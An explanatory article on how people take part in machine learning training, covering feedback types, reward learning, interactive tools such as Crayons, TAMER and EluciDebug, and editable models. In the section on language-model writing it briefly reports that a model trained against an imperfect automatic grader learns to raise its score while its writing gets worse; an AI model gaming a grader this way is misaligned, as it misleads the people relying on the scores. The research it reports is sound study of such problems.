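# How people take part in machine learning training to understand and control models

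## The training loop and where people can act in it

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer sets these by running the model on examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, changing the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. This cycle is called the training loop. People usually prepare the data and settings, start the loop, and look at the model once it ends. But they can also take part during training by labeling examples, pointing out mistakes, changing what counts as a mistake, or altering a run in progress. Some do this to find out what a model is learning, and others to change what it learns.

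### One step of training

The smallest useful case is a model with one parameter, w, that takes an input x and predicts w times x. The training data holds one example, with x = 1 and a target of 3. If w starts at 1, the model predicts 1. Training uses a single number, called the loss, to measure how wrong the prediction is. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (1 − 3)² = 4.

The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as the parameter w rises. The computer uses it to determine which way to move w. For this model the gradient is 2x(wx − 3), which is −4 at the starting point. A negative slope means that a larger w will lower the loss, so the computer moves w up, against the gradient. The size of each update is the size of the gradient multiplied by a setting called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises w by 0.4 to 1.4, and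 the loss falls to 2.56. A second step takes w to 1.72 and the loss to about 1.64.

With a learning rate of 1.1, the same gradient produces a step of 4.4. This moves w to 5.4, well past the target of 3, and the loss rises to 5.76. The next step moves w back to 0.12, and the loss rises to 8.29. Each update multiplies the difference between w and 3 by (1 − 2 × learning rate). At a rate of 0.1 that factor is 0.8, so w gets closer to the target. At 1.1 it is −1.2, so each update moves w to the other side of the target and farther from it. A rate of 0.5 would reach the target in one step, but this is easy to know only because the model is so small.

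Real datasets hold many examples, and a step normally averages the gradients of a small group of them, called a batch. Suppose the batch also contains an example with x = 2 and a target of 6. Its gradient at w = 1 is −16, the average of the two gradients is −10, and a learning rate of 0.1 takes w to 2 instead of 1.4. Setting w to 3 would fit both examples exactly, but the one with the larger input contributes more to the step.

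A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Someone who saved a checkpoint at w = 1, before the bad step, can load it, lower the learning rate to 0.1 and resume training.

### Seeing and changing

Taking part in training can let a person see what the training is doing and change it, but often it allows only one of these.

In the run with the high learning rate, someone watching a chart would see the loss go from 4 to 5.76 to 8.29 and know that something was wrong. Ordinary monitoring dashboards only plot these numbers, as Zhang, Lu and Deng (2025) point out in *Interactive Training*. A practitioner who spots trouble typically has to stop the job, edit the settings and start again. Research on explaining models has had a similar gap. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) observe in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that explanations let people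 inspect a system's reasoning but leave them "passive observers" with no control over it.

Someone can also move w without seeing it, since changing the target from 3 to 2 sends w toward 2. People are normally in this position in active learning, where the algorithm picks the examples they label. Their labels change the model, but as Teso and colleagues note, they find out nothing about what the model has learned or how their last label affected it.

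*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which people taught a robot by answering its stream of questions. The questions helped the robot learn faster, but participants found them annoying, and some reported that they would "lose track of what they were teaching." These are self-reports about one robot, but they show that a person can supply useful labels while understanding the learner less and less.

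### Points of entry

There are five places where a person can act on training, and the one-parameter model is enough to show what each does.

| Point of entry | What a person changes | Effect in the one-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The examples or their targets | Changing the target from 3 to 2 makes training head for w = 2 |
| Objective | The loss | Adding w² to the loss as a penalty on large values moves the best w from 3 to 1.5 |
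| Model structure | Which parameters exist and what values they may take | Forbidding values above 2 stops w at 2, with a loss of 1 |
| Run settings | The learning rate, the batch size, the checkpoint to resume from | Lowering the rate from 1.1 to 0.1 turns a growing loss into a shrinking one |
| Stopping | When training ends and which version people use | Stopping after one step at a rate of 0.1 leaves w at 1.4 |

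The top three rows follow from the mathematical statement of training. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes training as a search through an allowed set of parameter values Θ for the values θ that minimize the sum of the losses L(x, y; θ) over a dataset D. Anything an expert wants from the model must then be expressed as a new dataset D′, a new loss L′ or a new allowed set Θ′.

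In one example, a public official looks at a model that predicts whether a project proposal will get funding. The official asks that the predicted likelihood rise with the size of the population. An engineer can add or remove training examples so that the data follow this pattern, add a term to the loss that penalizes the model for breaking it, or search only among parameter values that satisfy it.

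These methods differ in how reliably they prevent violations, though they may sound the same to the official. Restricting the parameters rules out violations altogether. With a penalty, training weighs violations against the rest of the loss, so some may remain. Added examples work only as well as the model generalizes from them. Chen and colleagues concede that translating a request into any of these forms is the hard part, and some wishes, such as respect for a social norm, may be hard to state precisely in mathematical terms.

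Chen and colleagues leave run settings out of their scheme because it is hard to get usable advice about them from someone without technical training, but these settings are an obvious place for an engineer to act. Zhang and colleagues' software lets a person change the learning rate, update the data, return to a checkpoint or pause without ending the job, and it applies each command at the next gradient step. A control point is a moment like this between updates, when a running job accepts requested changes.

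The decision to stop, also listed in the table, determines which model people get. In the extreme case, an expert may say that no model is appropriate for the task. Chen and colleagues otherwise set this question aside, but they think practitioners should take that answer seriously.

### Where interactive machine learning came from

Interactive machine learning is training in which a person gives feedback in short cycles and sees the updated model each time. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Wondimu, Visser and Buche, 2022) traces the idea to work in the late 1980s on query learning, in which an algorithm learns an unknown concept from the answers to queries about it. The phrase was in use by 2000, when Ware, Frank and colleagues at the University of Waikato put it in the title of a working paper about letting users build classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. According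 to Amershi and colleagues, Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University brought the term into the study of human-computer interaction with their own *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003).

Fails and Olsen built a tool called Crayons to help interface designers train image classifiers. An interface that follows a hand or a laser dot through a camera needs a classifier to decide which pixels belong to the hand or the dot. In their experience, adjusting one manually could take weeks or months, and most interface designers lacked the skills to try. With Crayons, the designer brushes a few strokes of "skin" and "background" over a photograph, and the program trains a classifier and shows over the picture how it labeled each pixel. The designer then paints over the mistakes and has the program train a new classifier. In the skin example, the first classifier labeled too much of the hand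 as background. After a correction, the next one labeled some of the background as skin, and another round of painting fixed most of that.

The method depended on speed. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, a companion paper from the same year, Fails and Olsen set a limit of one to three seconds for producing each new classifier. Neural networks took far too long to train, so they used decision trees, which classify by a series of threshold tests. Finding the best threshold for each property of the pixels was also slow, so they deliberately accepted worse trees and had the program look only at the middle fifth of the values. They reasoned that a designer who could correct errors quickly would make up for a cruder classifier.

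In a test, five people with brief training each worked on four problems until their classifier agreed with a careful hand-made classification on 98 percent of pixels. The skin classifier took an average of 5 minutes 20 seconds and the laser spot classifier took 39 seconds. No attempt took more than seven minutes. People who painted a little between rounds of training often finished sooner than those who painted a lot.

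Fails and Olsen note that five users are too few for statistical significance, but the gap between minutes and weeks is large. A bigger weakness is that nobody timed a programmer on the same tasks. Another is that the hand-made classification covered the training images, so the 98 percent figure is weak evidence of how well these classifiers would do on new images.

Amershi and colleagues later described the updates in such systems as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately, in one respect and by a small amount. They contrast this with a project in which engineers grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The biochemists would criticize the groups at a meeting ("these two proteins should not be in the same cluster"), the engineers would recompute them, and everyone would meet again. The engineers eventually grew frustrated and wrote algorithms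 that allowed many rounds in one sitting. With shorter cycles, end users (the people who use a model) can also take part without knowing any machine learning, because they can learn what works by trying it.

The person may change as well. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who was training a model to recognize her gestures and learned from its errors that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

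Crayons users could see which pixels the classifier got wrong, but not why. Teso and colleagues criticize the approach in general because people have to work out the model's logic from changes in its behavior, which makes it hard to anticipate which correction will help.

### Who is in control

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts the field by who controls the learning process. The system controls it in active learning, while in machine teaching human domain experts control it by deciding what to teach the model and in what order. In interactive machine learning, control passes back and forth between people and the system.

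Crayons can illustrate all three. In the version Fails and Olsen built, the designer looks at the current result and chooses where to paint next, which is interactive machine learning. An active learning version would pick a pixel where the classifier is least certain, at the edge of the hand, and have the designer label it as skin or not. A machine teacher might plan before starting to cover skin in daylight, then skin under lamps, then how hands differ from faces. The arrangement affects what each person has to know and how much time they spend, and a system can combine more than one.

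"Control" can also mean making the decisions when the system is in use, which leads to a different grouping. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) groups active learning with machine teaching because in both, people supply labels or knowledge but the AI decides. It contrasts these with a case in which a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee pain. An AI system suggests reconsidering, and the physician can accept the warning or overrule it.

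An expert may control everything a diagnostic model learns and have no say in the diagnoses it later issues. Anyone judging a system therefore needs both groupings, one for control over training and the other for control over decisions. Natarajan and colleagues add that accuracy is a reasonable measure when the model decides, but that when a person decides with the model's help, evaluation should measure how well the two do together, for example by looking at patients' health.

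### Explaining one prediction or a whole model

Explanation methods try to show people more about a model than they can learn from watching its outputs. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a book on interpretable machine learning, Molnar divides the methods that work on any model into local ones, which explain individual predictions, and global ones, which describe how a model behaves on average across a dataset.

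A small loan model shows the difference between local and global explanations. It computes a score from two input features, or properties of the data, as 2 × salary band + 1 × years in the current job. An applicant in salary band 4 with one year in the job gets 8 points from salary and 1 from the job. Another, in band 1 with nine years in the job, gets 2 and 9. These breakdowns are local explanations called attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. The weights 2 and 1 are the global explanation because they apply to every applicant. A neural network has no such short list of weights to read, so researchers have to estimate attributions or fit simple rules that approximate the whole model. Other local explanations identify the training examples or higher-level concepts behind a decision.

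A person who reads a series of sensible local explanations may conclude that the model is sound, even though it fails on cases that nobody has looked at. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, call this overselling the model's quality. They propose showing the person a summary of the classifier's behavior across different regions of the possible inputs, so that the person can look for examples the model gets wrong. In their simulations this did as well as or better than the alternatives, but simulated supervisors cannot show whether real people would read the summaries correctly. Averages can also hide a feature's influence, because a feature that raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount has an average effect of zero. Some systems also let people correct the explanation itself.

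### A loop that does not provide oversight

Any of these arrangements might be called "human in the loop," a phrase also used in promises about the safety of AI systems. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase should not reassure anyone. Their title, modeled on "greenwashing," refers to language that uses a human presence to make a system look as good as possible.

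Wilson and colleagues start their argument from robotics, where sensors sent information to a controller, instructions went back to the machine's moving parts, and engineers could extend this loop to include a person. In everyday speech, though, someone kept "in the loop" merely receives information and isn't normally expected to act. Wilson and colleagues think the phrase makes it easy to mistake being informed for being able to act. They add that most deployed decision systems have no loop of either kind to justify the metaphor, because information comes in from many places, a decision goes out, and nothing routinely returns to the sources.

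They make an exception for interactive machine learning, which can fairly be called a loop because a person's feedback goes back into the model and changes what it does next. But they add two qualifications. The first is that such systems are nowhere near ready for use where the consequences are serious. They offer no evidence for this, and it is too sweeping as a claim about deployment in general. Amershi and colleagues could already point in 2014 to product and film recommenders that learn from their users' ratings, although a bad film recommendation has little consequence.

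The other qualification, that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight," is more convincing. A Crayons user can correct the classifier as often as she likes, and her corrections may make errors rarer. But once she exports it, those corrections give her no way to notice or stop the next error. Overseeing decisions requires a separate arrangement in which someone sees the decision in time and has the power to change it.

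Even then it may not help. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. They advise anyone who comes across the phrase to ask whether the human takes part in training or in decisions. If the answer is decisions, they suggest asking what evidence there is that the human's presence changes the outcome.

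## Deciding what to ask people for

To teach a robot to restock warehouse shelves, a worker could name the objects in photographs, choose the better of two grasps, guide the arm by hand or explain what the robot did wrong. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) use this robot as their example in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*. They argue that the choice of what to ask for affects the trained model because it determines what the computer can infer from each answer. It also affects how well people teach, since some questions are harder or more tiring than others.

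Researchers know less about the effect on teaching. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons) showed that mental effort and perceived ease of use differ significantly between kinds of input. But Cui and colleagues found no study that had directly tested whether these differences change what the model learns.

### What each kind of input involves

The table lists kinds of input roughly in order of how much each answer conveys, from least to most. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, while a comment can contain a verdict, a reason and a suggested fix.

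| Input | What the person sees | What they supply | How it becomes an update | Expertise needed | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | One example | Its class | The loss penalizes predictions that differ from the label | Recognizing the class | Careless labels, and no room for a reason |
| Comparisons | Two outputs | Which is better, or a tie | The loss favors a higher predicted score for the chosen output | Judging quality | Both outputs may be bad |
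| Scores during action | An agent at work | Approval or disapproval | A model learns to predict the scores, and the agent acts to raise them | Judging behavior | Delays, fatigue and shifting standards |
| Demonstrations | A task to carry out | A full performance | The agent imitates it or infers its goal | Doing the task | The reasons stay hidden |
| Marked input features | An example or a list of its features | Which words or image regions should matter | The program changes feature weights or adds a penalty to the loss | Knowing the subject | A feature may matter in one case and not in another |
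| Corrected explanations | A prediction and an explanation of it | Which parts of the explanation are wrong | The loss penalizes reliance on the wrong features | Knowing the subject and reading explanations | The explanation may misrepresent the model |
| Rearranged examples | A map of how the model groups examples | New positions | The loss pulls the model's internal layout toward the new map | Reading the map | People impose groupings that do not help |
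| Comments | An output or a performance | A verdict, reasons and suggestions | A language model turns them into training data, grading rules or program changes | Knowing the subject | They take time to write, and a model can misread them |

EluciDebug, a message classifier that lets users adjust the importance of individual words, is an example of training with marked features. The table leaves out commands to a running job, such as lowering the learning rate, because they contain no judgment about an example or an output.

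Asking for answers that convey more leaves the algorithm less choice over what to ask. When the person picks from a fixed set of options, the algorithm can search for the most useful question. A robot with 100 possible movements can ask about 4,950 different pairs of them, but it has only one way to request a demonstration from a given position. But fixed options also limit what the person can express. Cui and colleagues point out that a worker shown two equally bad grasps cannot express how the robot should hold the object.

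### Turning answers into a loss

Several of these methods come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent (a program that chooses actions) by trial and error to earn a higher score, called the reward. When nobody can write a formula for the reward, a second model, the reward model, can learn to predict it from people's answers.

A rating works like the targets in ordinary training, so the loss can be the squared error. A comparison has no target number, so researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two predicted rewards, a and b, into the probability that a person prefers the first:

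P(first preferred) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With predicted rewards of 1 and 0, the probability that the person chooses the first option is 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they choose the first and 1.31 if they choose the second. An answer that contradicts the reward model's prediction therefore changes the model more than one that agrees.

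In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking figures and highway driving. They used squared error for ratings and for "descriptions," scores for a group of similar situations. They used the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and preferences between groups of situations. The formula works for demonstrations because the program can treat each one as preferred to random behavior.

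Comparisons, the standard choice, had no clear advantage. Descriptions and preferences between groups generally produced the best agents, and descriptions held up better than ratings and comparisons when the researchers added errors to the feedback. But a computer generated all the feedback from the true reward, and each description was the exact average reward of a group of situations. People would have to estimate that average. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting real descriptions is difficult.

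*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), however, proves that comparisons leave less doubt about the agent's goal than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration shows only that one route is at least as good as the others from the same starting point, while a comparison can involve any two routes. The proof considers which possible goals correct answers of each kind could rule out in total, so it does not settle which kind reveals more per minute of someone's time.

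### Choosing which examples to ask about

With a limited number of labels, it matters which examples people see. Active learning often picks those with the highest entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For a prediction with two possible answers and a probability p for one of them, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a spam filter gives one unlabeled email a 0.51 probability of being spam and another a probability of 0.95. The entropy is 0.9997 bits for the first and 0.286 bits for the second. The algorithm therefore selects the first email for a person to label, because the filter gives spam and not spam almost equal probability.

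The person never sees the second email, which may be an invoice from a new supplier that the filter has wrongly rated as almost certain spam. If so, the error stays in the model, and nobody finds out that the filter treats invoices as spam. Even if the filter's probabilities are accurate, one in twenty emails given a 0.95 probability of being spam is legitimate. The person sees mostly borderline cases, so they get little idea of how the filter handles ordinary mail. Adding some randomly chosen emails to the queue would reveal some of the high-confidence mistakes, although most of those labels would only confirm the filter's predictions.

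High entropy also does not guarantee a useful answer. Cui and colleagues instead measure information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters. Suppose ten versions of the filter all fit the labels so far. If five are sure an email is spam and five are sure it is not, a label rules out half of them. If all ten give it a 0.5 probability of being spam because the email itself is ambiguous, a label rules out none. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so entropy alone does not distinguish them.

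### Scoring an agent while it acts

Some people can judge a behavior but cannot program or perform it. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of flying a simulated helicopter. Its method, TAMER, borrows from animal training. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. A model learns to predict this feedback, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

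Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.4 for moving a Tetris piece left and 0.3 for moving it right. The agent moves left, and the trainer gives a score of −1. The error is −1.4, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the prediction for moving left drops to 0.26. The next time this situation comes up, the agent will try moving right, and disapproval is usually enough to make it explore like this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has to work out which of many past actions led to a reward that may arrive much later. A human trainer has already considered an action's consequences when scoring it, so TAMER treats a score as a judgment of what the agent has just done. But people take time to react, and in Knox and Stone's experience they can score individual actions that are several seconds apart, but not several actions a second. TAMER ignores the absence of a score, because the trainer may be satisfied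 or may have stopped paying attention.

In the Tetris experiment, trainers without a computer science background were told to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of training. Agents with human trainers learned to play reasonably well in far fewer games than programs that learned alone.

Later methods interpret scores differently. Deep TAMER (2018) keeps the original interpretation but uses a neural network, which lets agents learn from images. Advise (2013) treats scores as direct evidence of which action is right. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), work from 2017 showed that scores depend on how the agent currently behaves. A trainer may praise a clumsy attempt on the first day and disapprove of a similar one a week later, so a program that treats both scores as a fixed reward will learn from contradictory data.

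Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out in *GUIDE* that most early studies had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. For their own study, they recruited 50 people with no training in the tasks, who scored agents continuously by moving a mouse instead of pressing buttons for good, neutral and bad. The agents played bowling, searched a maze for treasure and chased an opponent. Ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30 percent compared with the same kind of agent without human help. A second network learned to imitate each person's scores so that training could continue after that person left.

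Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalyzed those scores and found that people had often rated nearly identical behavior very differently at different times. They think standards rose as the agents improved, which Knox and Stone had suspected but not tested. Lapses in attention could produce the same pattern. To deal with both problems, Ji and Chen compare only scores from the same five seconds, which turns ten scores into 45 pairs, and count small differences as ties. Leaving out either step made the agents perform worse.

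This worked in all three games with feedback from the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, the agents did slightly worse than GUIDE's at finding treasure. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model on each person's scores and had the 50 models vote on which behavior was better. Agents trained on the votes did best in every game, and in the two maze games they beat agents trained with a reward formula that experts designed.

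Voting does not remove a bias that most people share. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines one such bias, a tendency to give robots positive scores, and how it relates to the robots' appearance.

### Demonstrations with a spoken explanation

A demonstration shows what to do but often leaves the reason unclear. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) had 20 soccer players without a programming background explain tactics aloud while acting them out in a mixed-reality headset. A model that handles both images and text wrote a program from each recording. The system then showed the player a flowchart of the program and had an avatar act it out with narration. Players could correct the program once after seeing the flowchart and once after watching the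 avatar, by speaking and pointing, and the model rewrote it. Unlike in the training loop described earlier, these corrections change a program and not the model's parameters.

Kim and colleagues measured completeness, the share of a player's own hand-drawn flowchart that also appeared in the system's flowchart, and correctness, the player's rating of the avatar's performance against a fixed list of requirements. After correction, completeness rose by an average of 16.68 percent among 12 participants (p = 0.03). Correctness rose by 6.87 percent among 18 participants, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

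The players graded programs they had taught and corrected themselves, and they knew which version came second, so even the significant result may be too favorable. But 16 of the 20 gave feedback only once, and nobody could give it more than twice, so more rounds might have helped.

Seven of the 20 improved on neither measure. In four cases the program froze while waiting for a condition that never came true, and the screen didn't show the player which condition it was. Two players wanted the avatar to run in a curve, which the commands did not allow. Another ended the feedback with "Okay, we can stop here," and the model took this as an instruction and cut the program short.

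The players' explanations made a difference. Of the ten players whose programs scored above 80 percent before any correction, nine had stated the purpose of their actions and seven had described what to do if things went differently. The model was worse at picking up what players showed but didn't say. When one player stayed near a teammate while saying to move to the side of the field, the model recorded only the move to the side. Anyone collecting demonstrations can apply this with little effort by asking people why they do something and when they would do something else.

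### Moving examples on the model's map

A neural network converts each input into a long list of internal numbers, and inputs with similar numbers tend to get similar predictions. *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) projects these lists onto a two-dimensional map where each dot is an example and each color a class. People can drag single dots or whole classes. The program measures how the changes affect the center, spread and separation of the classes, then adds a term to the loss that pulls the model toward the new arrangement. This term has the same weight as the usual classification loss.

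Fourteen people with widely varying experience in machine learning used the tool on two partly trained models. One model classified small photographs and the other recognized physical activities from wearable sensors. Each person could rearrange the map at four points during training. Every run beat ordinary training. The best runs did so by 1.6 percentage points on the photographs, reaching 87.3 percent, and by about 2.2 points on the sensor data, reaching 75 percent.

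It is less clear that human intuition caused the gains. Most participants moved dots toward the center of their class, and many pulled the classes apart. A program could do both without a person, but the study compared HILL only with ordinary training. Some participants moved similar classes closer together, and one deliberately reversed an earlier strategy. If such different approaches all beat ordinary training, the extra term in the loss may matter more than where people put the dots. Participants also saw the model's accuracy on the validation data that the study used for its results, so they could adjust their choices to fit that data.

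The evidence on understanding is mixed too. One participant said the model was "not so much a black box anymore," but also said, "I'm obviously doing something wrong." People's ratings of how well they understood the map and the model's weaknesses varied with whether their changes had improved accuracy, so they may have felt they understood the model because their changes worked. Geissler and colleagues also warn that users may impose their own idea of how the classes relate, such as keeping birds near airplanes because both fly.

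### Comments on a language model's writing

For tasks such as writing stories, no program can check whether an answer is correct, and experts cannot read every draft a model produces in training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use expert comments to improve an automatic grader, which then scores the drafts. Training against an imperfect grader works for a while, but eventually the model learns to raise its score while its writing gets worse. At that point, they pause training, collect expert comments on the model's latest drafts, update the grader and resume training.

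They tested this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research. The upper limit for each task was the improvement from having the expert score every draft, which took on the order of 100,000 scores. The table gives the share of that improvement each method achieved.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
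|---|---|---|
| Automatic grader without expert comments | 8% | 39% |
| Comments used to rewrite the grader's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Comments used to train the grader | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the grader's instructions took few resources, but on the research plans the unmodified grader did at least as well. Training the grader on the comments was much more effective. The written reasons were essential, because a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 training steps after every update. In the story task, comments without scores worked as well as comments with scores.

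Ye and Benton also tried sending the expert the drafts on which the grader's own scores varied most, or those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither method made the rewritten grader agree with the expert more than choosing drafts at random did. This result comes from one setting, but it is a reason to test a selection method against random choice before relying on it.

No human expert took part in the study. A stronger language model wrote the comments, so fatigue and boredom did not affect them. Even the story experiments with the fewest reviews used around 3,000. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 500 hours to write that many.

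### Choosing on a small budget

If lay users have an hour or two, labels and comparisons are the safest choice, because people need little instruction to start and several can answer the same question as a check. Labels suit tasks with definite answers. Comparisons are better when people can recognize quality but would struggle to score it, and they should allow ties. When there are many unlabeled examples, active learning can reduce the number of labels needed, provided that some of the examples people label are chosen at random.

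Live scoring also needs little expertise, and it gives the agent feedback on its mistakes as it makes them. But scores from one person are unreliable. The 50 people in the GUIDE study gave about 25 minutes of feedback each, or 21 hours in total. A project with only two or three trainers cannot rely on voting to cancel out their errors, but it can still compare scores within short periods, which takes no extra effort. Demonstrations make more sense when people can perform the task well and a few examples cover most situations the agent will face.

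An expert's time is usually too valuable to spend on labels that others could provide. Marking features can be a better use of it, since a radiologist's feedback that the hospital's logo should not matter applies to every scan that contains it. Corrected explanations are useful when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, because its loss on that example is already low and another correct label would barely change the model. Comments can address both problems, but the current evidence for training on them comes from thousands of reviews, so someone with a few dozen might do better to use them to write clear grading rules by hand. Rearranging examples is the hardest to justify on a small budget, unless people also want to explore how the model groups its data.

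Cui and colleagues doubt that any one kind of input is best for a given task, and suggest that combinations may work better. For a robot, a few demonstrations could establish the basic movement, and comparisons could then refine it without anyone having to perform it perfectly. A short pilot can help researchers choose between two methods. A few people spend the same amount of time on each, and the researchers then test the resulting models on examples not used in training.

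## Using a model that people can read and edit

Labels, comparisons and comments affect a model through the loss, so the people who give them cannot see which parameters will change or by how much. An alternative is to use a model whose parts people can understand, so that they can change a part they think is wrong. In the loan model described earlier, someone who thinks that salary counts for too much can lower its weight. Some methods let people correct explanations of a model they cannot read, but those explanations may misrepresent the model, whereas the weights people read in the loan model are the ones that produce the score.

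Few useful models are as small as this one, but researchers have built text classifiers, medical risk models and neural networks that people can partly read and edit. One of these is a language model with 8 billion parameters.

### Adjusting how much a word counts

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, the message classifier mentioned earlier. The prototype looks like an email program with a folder for each topic. It is meant for someone like an engineer who has one folder for a work project and another for the office sports pool. She knows that a message about hockey belongs in the second folder, but an ordinary classifier might need weeks or months of labeled messages to learn this, and by then the hockey season may be over.

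The program uses a multinomial naive Bayes classifier. It scores each folder by taking the folder's share of the labeled messages and multiplying it by a probability for each word in the new message. The model is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other, which gives each word a separate effect that people can read. The probability of a word in a folder is

P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

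F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labeled messages, and p is a small extra count, usually 1, called the smoothing term. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. Without the smoothing term, a word that never occurred in a folder's labeled messages would have a probability of 0 there, so one such word in a new message would rule the folder out.

EluciDebug lets people adjust this smoothing term, p. It shows a bar for each word in each folder, and dragging a bar up raises that word's p, which has the same effect as the word occurring more often in that folder. Suppose the classifier uses 10 words, which occur 100 times in total in the hockey folder, and 3 of those occurrences are "ice". With every smoothing term at 1, the probability of "ice" is 4/110, or 0.036. Raising its term to 10 adds 9 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which gives 13/119,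 or 0.109.

If "ice" also has a probability of 4/110 in the baseball folder, it favored neither folder before the change. Now each occurrence in a message triples the odds that the message is about hockey. The larger denominator also makes the other nine words slightly less probable in the hockey folder. For example, another word with 3 occurrences drops from 4/110 to 4/119.

As the person labels more messages, the word counts grow and a fixed smoothing term matters less. If the counts grew tenfold, to 1,000 occurrences in total and 30 of "ice," a term of 10 would give "ice" a probability of 40/1,019, or 0.039, only 28 percent more than it would have without the adjustment. EluciDebug therefore rescales the terms so that p stays in proportion to F, and the sum of the terms stays in proportion to the sum of the counts. The term for "ice" rises to 100, the sum of the terms rises to 190, and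 the probability stays at 130/1,190, or 0.109.

Kulesza and colleagues wanted a person's adjustments to keep their relative strength no matter how many labels the person adds later, because people stop giving feedback to a system that seems to ignore it. Other researchers had found this with learning thermostats. However, a mistaken adjustment also keeps its relative strength, so the person has to notice and undo it.

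This rule follows from one of the design's seven principles. The first three in the table are about explanations, and the other four are about corrections.

| Principle | What EluciDebug does |
|---|---|
| Be sound: do not describe the model as simpler than it is | Explains each prediction by both things that determine it, the words and the folder sizes |
| Be complete: leave out nothing the model uses | Lists every word the classifier uses |
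| Do not overwhelm people | Starts with only 10 words |
| Be actionable | Makes the bars that show a word's importance the controls for changing it |
| Be reversible | Offers unlimited undo, because feedback can make a classifier worse |
| Always honor feedback | Rescales adjustments as labels accumulate |
| Show small changes | Marks each rise or fall in confidence with an arrow, and messages that changed folder with a gray background |

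A complete explanation of a large classifier can overwhelm people, so Kulesza and colleagues made the classifier small enough to explain in full. If it had used 10,000 words, showing only the ten that mattered most would have hidden the rest. Their classifier starts with the 10 words that best separate the folders, since using up to 50 brought no improvement in their tests, and people can then add or remove words. In an experiment, people with these controls understood their classifier better than people who could only label messages.

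### Redrawing a curve

Word counts suit text, but the effect of a measurement such as age can rise, level off and fall again. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The constant β₀ is the starting score, and each f is a curve that shows how much one input adds to or subtracts from the score at each of the input's values. For yes-or-no outcomes, the score is the logarithm of the odds. Because the model only adds the curves, a person can change one without changing the others.

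*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing these curves in a web browser. One of its examples is a model trained on hospital records to predict whether a patient will die of pneumonia. Its age curve runs from −0.4 for people in their twenties to 0.5 for people in their nineties, so with everything else equal, the older patient has about 2.5 times the odds of dying.

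After age 100, however, the curve drops to the level of patients about 30 years younger. The drop might be due to chance, since there are few such patients, or people who live that long might be unusually resilient. The physicians feared that a hospital using the model would deny care to very old people who needed it. The team selected the part of the curve after age 100 and raised it to the level of slightly younger patients.

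GAM Changer then recalculated the model's accuracy on 5,000 patients from the training data. Accuracy fell by 0.0004 because the edited model wrongly predicted that two patients who had survived would die. Both were among the 28 patients whose ages were in the edited range. Overall accuracy doesn't show which patients an edit affects, but another panel compared these 28 with the whole dataset on every other input. It showed that women were overrepresented, because women live longer on average.

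Accuracy can also be the wrong measure for an edit. The same model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated patients with asthma sooner and more intensively. The pattern is real in the records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit might send these patients home. The team removed the effect of asthma from the model. An edit like this can reduce accuracy on past records and still make the model safer, because those records reflect the care patients received.

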